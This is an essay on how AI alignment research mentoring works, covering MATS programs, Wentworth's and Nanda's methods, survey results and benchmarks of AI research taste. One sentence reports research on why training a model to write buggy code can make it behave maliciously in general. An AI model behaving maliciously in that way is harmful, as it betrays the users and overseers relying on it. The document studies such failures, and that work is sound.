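Wentworth ran a longer version online in late 2022, with sessions four days a week for six weeks. Most lasted about an hour, so the course had not much more than 24 hours of workshops. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, written by a participant, describes it day by day.

The participant liked the course and wanted to repeat several exercises. One good assignment was to pick a mathematical topic slightly too hard to understand, learn it and explain it in writing, though the participant never finished the explanation. Another was to define the "boundary" of an agent mathematically. The participant had never thought of trying this and was surprised that interesting ideas came quickly.

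Experiment week went badly. Participants trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, then computed mathematical properties of it and tried to work out what they had measured. The participant and some others got stuck on both parts. A session on inventing measuring instruments for alignment also produced little, and the participant would have liked more examples from the history of science first. In another exercise, participants had to write a program that would solve part of the alignment problem on an imaginary, infinitely fast computer. The participant could not think how to begin, so never reached the obstacles the exercise was meant to reveal.

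Wentworth conceded in reply that many exercises had needed more time and attention than he gave them. He also said he had run the conjecture workshop badly and had not stressed enough that a conjecture needs some properties to assume and others to derive from them. Many participants defined a concept but never made a claim about it. He later recorded linear algebra lectures that covered much of what people had struggled with in experiment week.

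These failures fit Nanda's advice to learn the fast skills first, since someone who cannot yet run an experiment gets no practice interpreting it. Wentworth also became more doubtful about training. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he wrote that he had tried it to some extent and now thought nothing could replace years of technical study. He recommended recruiting people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a physicist a few years past a PhD. Mentors can still use his workshops to show fellows what to practice, but he no longer expects the workshops to make up for a weak technical background.

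### Does copying a mentor spread the mentor's mistakes?

A fellow who learns to predict a mentor perfectly will also predict the mentor's mistakes. In May 2023, MATS responded to the worry that fellows would defer to their mentors and stop questioning important assumptions. It told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor sees the field without having to agree. Fellows' research plans had to explain which danger the project addressed and how it would help. MATS also invited seminar speakers with opposing views and mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups. Several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged.

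One commenter replied that beginners should defer at first. If the field is making progress, experienced people know things that newcomers don't, and newcomers who learn mainly from each other will pick up bad habits. MATS agreed that the field fills with overconfident beginners if nobody learns from the experts, but said it also gets stuck in its existing ways of thinking when everybody defers.

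Some researchers go further than MATS. Olah quotes one who said most of his errors came from listening to mentors he respected, and that people had at first dismissed most of his best work. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people whose mentors were right to discourage them rarely talk about it. He also thought many doctoral students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

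Wentworth worries about what the whole field teaches newcomers. In 2022 he claimed that most of them waste years on dead ends or on problems of little value, and he offered an explanation in his 2024 essay. He imagines Alice, who spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves technical research. Bob works on an easier problem, debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He soon has results to show, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Over time, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their work matters. Wentworth adds that many newcomers also flinch when they glimpse a hard problem, then find excuses to work on an easier one.

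His evidence that they choose the wrong problems is weaker. He points out that he and two other well-known researchers, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, arrived by different routes at essentially the same problem: how to match an AI system's internal concepts to human ones. But he leaves out researchers who ended up working on other problems. One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what he criticizes is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. MATS had reported in 2023 that only 10% of its fellows were undergraduates and that the typical fellow was studying for a master's or a doctorate. Another reviewer found the essay insightful but thought people could also do great alignment work by following a well-developed curiosity.

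Wentworth's workshops pass on his taste as well. In one, he compared debate as an alignment method to jury trials and took juries' mistakes as a bad sign for it. The participant who described the course was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate before dismissing it, and so learned from Wentworth's taste without deferring to it.

Fellows can run the short experiments their mentor chooses and still write down their own predictions, so that each result tests both people's judgment. This doesn't work for choosing a research problem, because the answer may take years to arrive. For that choice, a fellow has more to gain from another of Olah's exercises, making the strongest case for a group of researchers with different taste and asking where their own community has been wrong in recent years. The commenter is probably right that beginners should let the mentor decide what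 they work on, but they don't have to adopt the mentor's reasons for thinking the work is important.

### Attacking an idea or drawing it out

Nanda teaches researchers to look for flaws in their own ideas. Before they test a hypothesis, he advises them to spend five minutes listing ways it could be false, and then to imagine an obnoxious skeptic who rejects every piece of evidence. He is most suspicious of exciting results, because most true results are not exciting. As a mentor, he looks for the flaws that fellows have missed.

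Wentworth's facilitators are not allowed to offer suggestions or point out ways an idea could fail. Their questioning can still be relentless. They interrupt, demand physical examples, make the other person repeat the claim slowly, and ask what kind of thing each term refers to.

The two methods mostly suit different stages. In Nanda's method, the attack begins once there is a definite hypothesis. When people are generating ideas, he wants them to write down at least 20 before judging any. Wentworth's game tree has participants attack proposals as soon as someone writes them down. The difficult case is a seemingly promising idea that the fellow cannot yet state clearly. In interpretability, a rough version may take an hour to test, so there is little reason to protect it from criticism. In theoretical work, there may be no experiment to run, and the mentor's objection may defeat a claim the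 fellow never meant to make.

A mentor can ask the fellow what would show the idea to be wrong. If the fellow has an answer, the idea is ready for criticism. If not, the mentor should first try to help the fellow develop it, but with a time limit, because the conjecture workshop showed that people can keep refining a definition without making a claim. Asking "What follows from that?" would have helped them without steering them toward someone else's idea.

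### When AI chooses the experiments

AI systems now have some of this taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran the code, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, also attempted the tasks with the same coding agent, but they could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The models were compared with the best human attempt at each task.

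The main measure was how much computing a contestant needed to reach a given score. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match an expert's 40-hour score is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

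The tasks were easier to judge than most alignment research, because contestants could use a quick and reliable score to see whether they were improving. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and did not explain how they calculated it. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts could see the score, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare under equal conditions.

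Models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest human contestants first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Mentors can teach the human contestants' habit in an afternoon, and a fellow who supervises agents will need it constantly.

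Originality is a weaker argument for human taste, because the researchers found no truly new component in the 540 model submissions they classified or in the human submissions.

*TasteVal* gives contestants the problem, so it does not test the ability to choose one. The proposal ratings collected by Baig and colleagues come closer to testing this. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher had a strong and clear preference, and estimated that other researchers would agree with 77% of those preferences. The best model tested in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. If models keep improving at the current pace, they may soon close that gap. On less clear-cut proposals, the researchers hardly agreed with each other.

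Mentors can therefore spend less time on choosing the next experiment when there is a good score to improve. Fellows can ask an agent what to run next and compare its choice and reasons with their own. Mentors can then use meetings for problems without a score, where someone has to decide what would count as progress and whether a measure captures it. But Nanda expects people to build slow skills on top of fast ones, and agents now do much of the fast work. Fellows who hand over every small decision may never get the practice they need for larger ones. It makes sense for them to keep designing some experiments themselves and to predict the results of those they leave to an agent.

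## What programs report, and how far it can be trusted

MATS surveys fellows and mentors about its programs and has asked alumni about their careers. Its most detailed results on mentoring come from 2023 and 2024, when cohorts were about half the size of the one it announced for summer 2026.

### How fellows rate their mentors

| Survey | Who answered | What they said about mentoring |
|---|---|---|
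| Summer 2023 | Fellows from a cohort of 60, with 15 mentors | Average rating 8.0 out of 10; 61% credited their mentor with at least half the program's value |
| Winter 2023–24 | 61 of 63 fellows, with 20 mentors (23 by another count) | Average rating 8.1 out of 10; 38% called mentorship the most valuable part |
| Alumni, 2024 | 72 people, or 46% of alumni of the first four programs | 72% called mentorship the most valuable part or a significant one; 82% said the same of their peers |

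The first two surveys asked different questions about mentorship, which may explain why the share of fellows who put their mentor first seems to fall from 61% to 38%. Rocket, Gil and colleagues asked fellows in 2023 how much of the program's value came from their mentor, and 61% said half or more. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* asked fellows to grade each part of the program separately, with "most valuable part" as the top grade. Fifteen of the 61 respondents didn't give any part that grade. About half of the others gave it to mentorship, and chance could easily explain the remaining gap between the two surveys in groups this small.

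Fellows can also like a mentor without giving them much credit. One fellow in 2023 put the mentor's share at 20%, saying the mentor had introduced the team to a few people, mostly listened, and reviewed their paper. Another put it at over 90% because the mentor kept noticing slight misconceptions. Rocket and colleagues found that fellows who would otherwise have worked at an alignment organization gave their mentors more of the credit, even after accounting for mentor ratings. Those fellows probably knew people in the field already and had less to gain from meeting the rest of the cohort. The 61% therefore depends partly on what else the fellows needed.

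In January 2026, MATS reported that fellows rated its latest program 9.4 out of 10 on average, with a median of 10. The rating covers the whole experience, including housing and company, and MATS did not say how many fellows answered.

### What a research manager is worth

The winter 2023–24 survey asked mentors and fellows how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as their research manager's help. The median answer was $3,000 for mentors and $1,000 for fellows. The median mentor also reported gaining four productive hours over the ten weeks, and the median fellow reported gaining ten hours. MATS suggests that mentors named larger grants because they earn more or value their time more highly.

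These are rough guesses about hypothetical money. Judging by the totals, only about 15 mentors answered, and their average of $5,900 was almost twice the median because a few large answers raised it. The answers about time are hard to reconcile. The median fellow reported accomplishing 10% more because of research management, but ten hours is only 2.5% of ten 40-hour weeks. Perhaps the meetings helped fellows use the rest of their time better, or people just picked round numbers.

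Some of the mentors' comments are more informative. Perez said the notes from his research manager gave him almost all the value of his one-to-one check-ins. Another mentor switched from group to individual meetings after fellows told the research manager they would prefer that. MATS reviewed its 2024 extension and found that research managers had helped more than in the main program, largely because mentors were less involved by then.

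### Careers and publications

In December 2026, MATS stated on its website that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It also reported more than 215 research publications in four years and over 17,000 citations, but did not explain how it calculated any of these numbers. In January it had reported about 80% of alumni, 160 papers and 7,800 citations. The lower percentage may reflect a different group of alumni or a different definition. Citations more than doubled while papers rose by about a third, but older papers keep gaining citations, so the total is weak evidence about recent mentoring.

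The 75% figure counts people by where they work now, and some of them would have been there without MATS. It also doesn't measure how secure their positions are. In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% were doing alignment work, but that included 29% doing independent research. At the time, MATS was also looking up every former fellow's job because the survey was incomplete.

Outcomes after the 2024 extension look less favorable. About five months after it ended, 18 of its 36 fellows answered questions, and three of those 18 had no job. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and succeeded. About 75% had published their results in some form, but this could be a blog post or a code repository. Posts on the forum LessWrong were the most common kind of publication in the alumni survey.

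In that survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining the two answers makes the result sound stronger than it is, because "possibly" is a weak claim.

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of the results, lists the ways respondents thought the program had helped them:

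- 32 named better research or technical skills.
- 30 named a stronger résumé.
- 24 named professional connections.
- 21 named a reference from their mentor.

Skill is the most common answer, but the other three together outnumber it. This matters for judging mentors because a reference may help a fellow get a job that an equally good researcher would otherwise have taken, which benefits the fellow more than the field. Answering was also voluntary, and according to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to respond.

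Publication counts for each program show how hard it is to separate the effects of mentoring from those of selection. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts how many people in MATS's alumni tracker have published at least once, separating those who stopped after the main program from those who continued into the extension.

| Main program | Published, main program only | Published, continued into extension |
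|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

In every cohort, fellows who continued into the extension were more likely to publish. The extra months with a mentor may have helped them finish their papers, but mentors also have to endorse fellows for the extension, and they probably favor those whose projects are going well. The summer 2025 fellows had less time to publish before the count, so their lower figures don't mean that the mentoring got worse.

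### Nanda's results

In his 2025 call for applications, Nanda reported that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. Almost all fellows in his recent cohorts had been joint first author of a paper at a leading machine learning conference. Seven former fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, he has worked with about 60 fellows.

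These are strong results, but Nanda chooses people by watching them do the same kind of work he later counts. Even without him, people who do well in his application task and sprint would probably have published more than most beginners, and some already had. Conmy, one of the seven, arrived with several good interpretability papers, though he says Nanda still added a fair amount.

Experience is a less likely explanation for the beginners' results. Halfway through the mid-2025 program, some of them had helped explain why training a model to write buggy code can make it behave maliciously in general. That is fast progress, but it could be due to Nanda's teaching or his skill at spotting talent.

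The people he turned down would make a useful comparison group. He helped eight to ten of them turn their sprint projects into papers, which is roughly a third or more of those he turned down if the mid-2025 intake was about the usual size. They did this without 12 weeks of weekly meetings, but nobody has compared the quality of their papers with that of papers by the people he accepted.

Nanda also reports that the median participant rates the online phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. The participants had applied for this kind of work and had to imagine the alternative. Because Nanda has little time for each of them, the rating probably reflects the sprint, the materials and the other participants more than individual mentoring.

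### What mentors' ratings of fellows measure

Mentors rate their fellows too. In winter 2023–24, they gave an average of 8.1 out of 10 on whether a fellow should receive support to continue, and thought that 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year. These predictions came from people who had picked the fellows themselves and often wanted the project to continue. Mentors also tended to rate fellows higher than the fellows rated themselves.

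Mentors use the scale differently. One said they gave 7s and 8s to fellows they were excited about and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 without an obvious reason, so an 8 from that mentor may be higher praise than a 9 from another.

MATS asks mentors to give separate ratings for a fellow's skill in the domain, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the program. This is known as a halo effect, in which a mentor impressed by a fellow's experiments also rates their knowledge and motivation highly. A fellow who wants to know what to improve will learn more from written comments than from four similar ratings.

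*MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of these analyses, reports that the average rating has also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in four successive programs. MATS says the bar has risen with every program, while one critic thinks the median fellow has clearly become worse as cohorts have grown. The steady average can't settle this disagreement, because mentors may adjust their expectations as the quality of fellows changes.

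Mentors' ratings correlate only weakly with the grades that reviewers give each fellow's research plan. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, named after two versions of that plan, reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three programs (1 would be perfect agreement). The grades also had almost no relation to later publications.

Effort may be part of the reason, since some mentors in the summer of 2023 told fellows to give the plan low priority and get on with their research. The graders were also looking for something different. In winter 2023–24, 60 of the 100 points were for explaining which danger the project addressed and how it would help. A fellow can do publishable work but explain its importance badly, or the reverse. If Wentworth is right that the field rewards easy problems, counting papers would not reveal the failure he worries about.

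### Has anyone compared ways of mentoring?

MATS has not published an experiment that assigns fellows to different mentoring styles or meeting schedules. The closest evidence it has published is a remark in its analysis of the 2024 alumni survey that the mentors alumni found less valuable generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. The most valuable mentors had more of both, and several worked at leading AI companies. This makes sense, but it can't show how much each factor matters. A mentor at a famous company also offers contacts and a reference that employers recognize.

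Comments from winter 2023–24 suggest that more mentor time matters when fellows get very little of it. One fellow with a remote mentor had a single weekly meeting of 20 to 30 minutes near the end, and got emotional support but almost no help with the project. Another enjoyed the freedom of having a mentor who knew the project only in outline, but would have liked more involvement. The median fellow that winter estimated that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, and nobody has shown whether a third hour would help.

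The summer 2023 survey had data that could support a better comparison. About half the fellows said their mentor discussed only the broad direction, while the other half said their mentor also dealt with details. Mentors also fell into two groups by how much time they spent with fellows, but those who dealt with details were not simply those who spent more time. However, fellows and mentors had chosen each other, and a fellow who needs detailed help may look for a mentor who gives it.

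MATS could test meeting frequency by randomly assigning half the fellows in each stream to one long meeting a week and the other half to two short ones. With 120 fellows, the test would have a good chance of detecting a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation, but less chance if fellows shared projects. It would miss smaller benefits that might still be worth a mentor's time.

To find out what the whole program adds, MATS would need to follow similar people who did not take part. It asked fellows in summer 2023 to compare the program with what they would have done otherwise, but only 17 answered. All 17 thought the alternative would have been less useful. People capable enough to be accepted are likely to have better alternatives than average, and MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

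In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explain only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three programs. These figures don't show that selection matters little, because they cover only admitted applicants, who differ less from one another than all applicants do.

MATS already has a better comparison group in the about 63 applicants it put on its waiting list for summer 2026. In two years' time, it could compare their work with that of fellows who narrowly got in. Kidd has agreed that an analysis by a capable independent team would be better than an internal one. He thinks fellows should be compared with juniors who get their own funding, move to a research hub and email mentors in the hope of a reply.

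Even a good comparison of averages could miss the most important results. MATS considers it plausible that between one and five fellows account for most of a cohort's impact. If so, a mentor who greatly helps one exceptional person may do more good than one who helps eight people slightly, even though the second would score higher on survey averages.

### What one mentor can measure

A single stream is too small for firm statistics, but a mentor can still keep records that are more useful than a satisfaction score.

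A program can track how often the mentor accepts the fellow's proposed next step. Before each check-in, the fellow writes down what they would do next, and the mentor then records whether they accepted, changed or replaced the proposal, and why. With weekly check-ins, eight fellows with their own projects would produce 96 proposals in 12 weeks. If the mentor replaces most of them in the first month and few in the last, the fellows are probably learning to direct their work. They may also be learning what the mentor likes, or the mentor may be getting tired of arguing. The mentor can occasionally show a colleague the fellow's proposal and the mentor's own version without saying whose is whose. The colleague's choice is only a rough check, given how often the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study disagreed.

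A mentor and fellow can track how long the fellow takes to notice a dead end. Once the fellow abandons an approach, they look back through the project updates for the first result that should have stopped it, and count the days between that result and the decision to stop. Dead ends look more obvious afterwards, so the fellow should write down in advance what result would make them stop. The mentor should also record who noticed the problem. If it is always the mentor, the fellow still depends on the weekly meeting, even if the delays are getting shorter.

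Six and twelve months after the program, the mentor asks every former fellow whether they are still doing research, who chose the question, and how much help they need. The results should include fellows who left the field. Some will have left because they could not get a visa or a grant, so the mentor should ask why they left before treating it as a failure of training.
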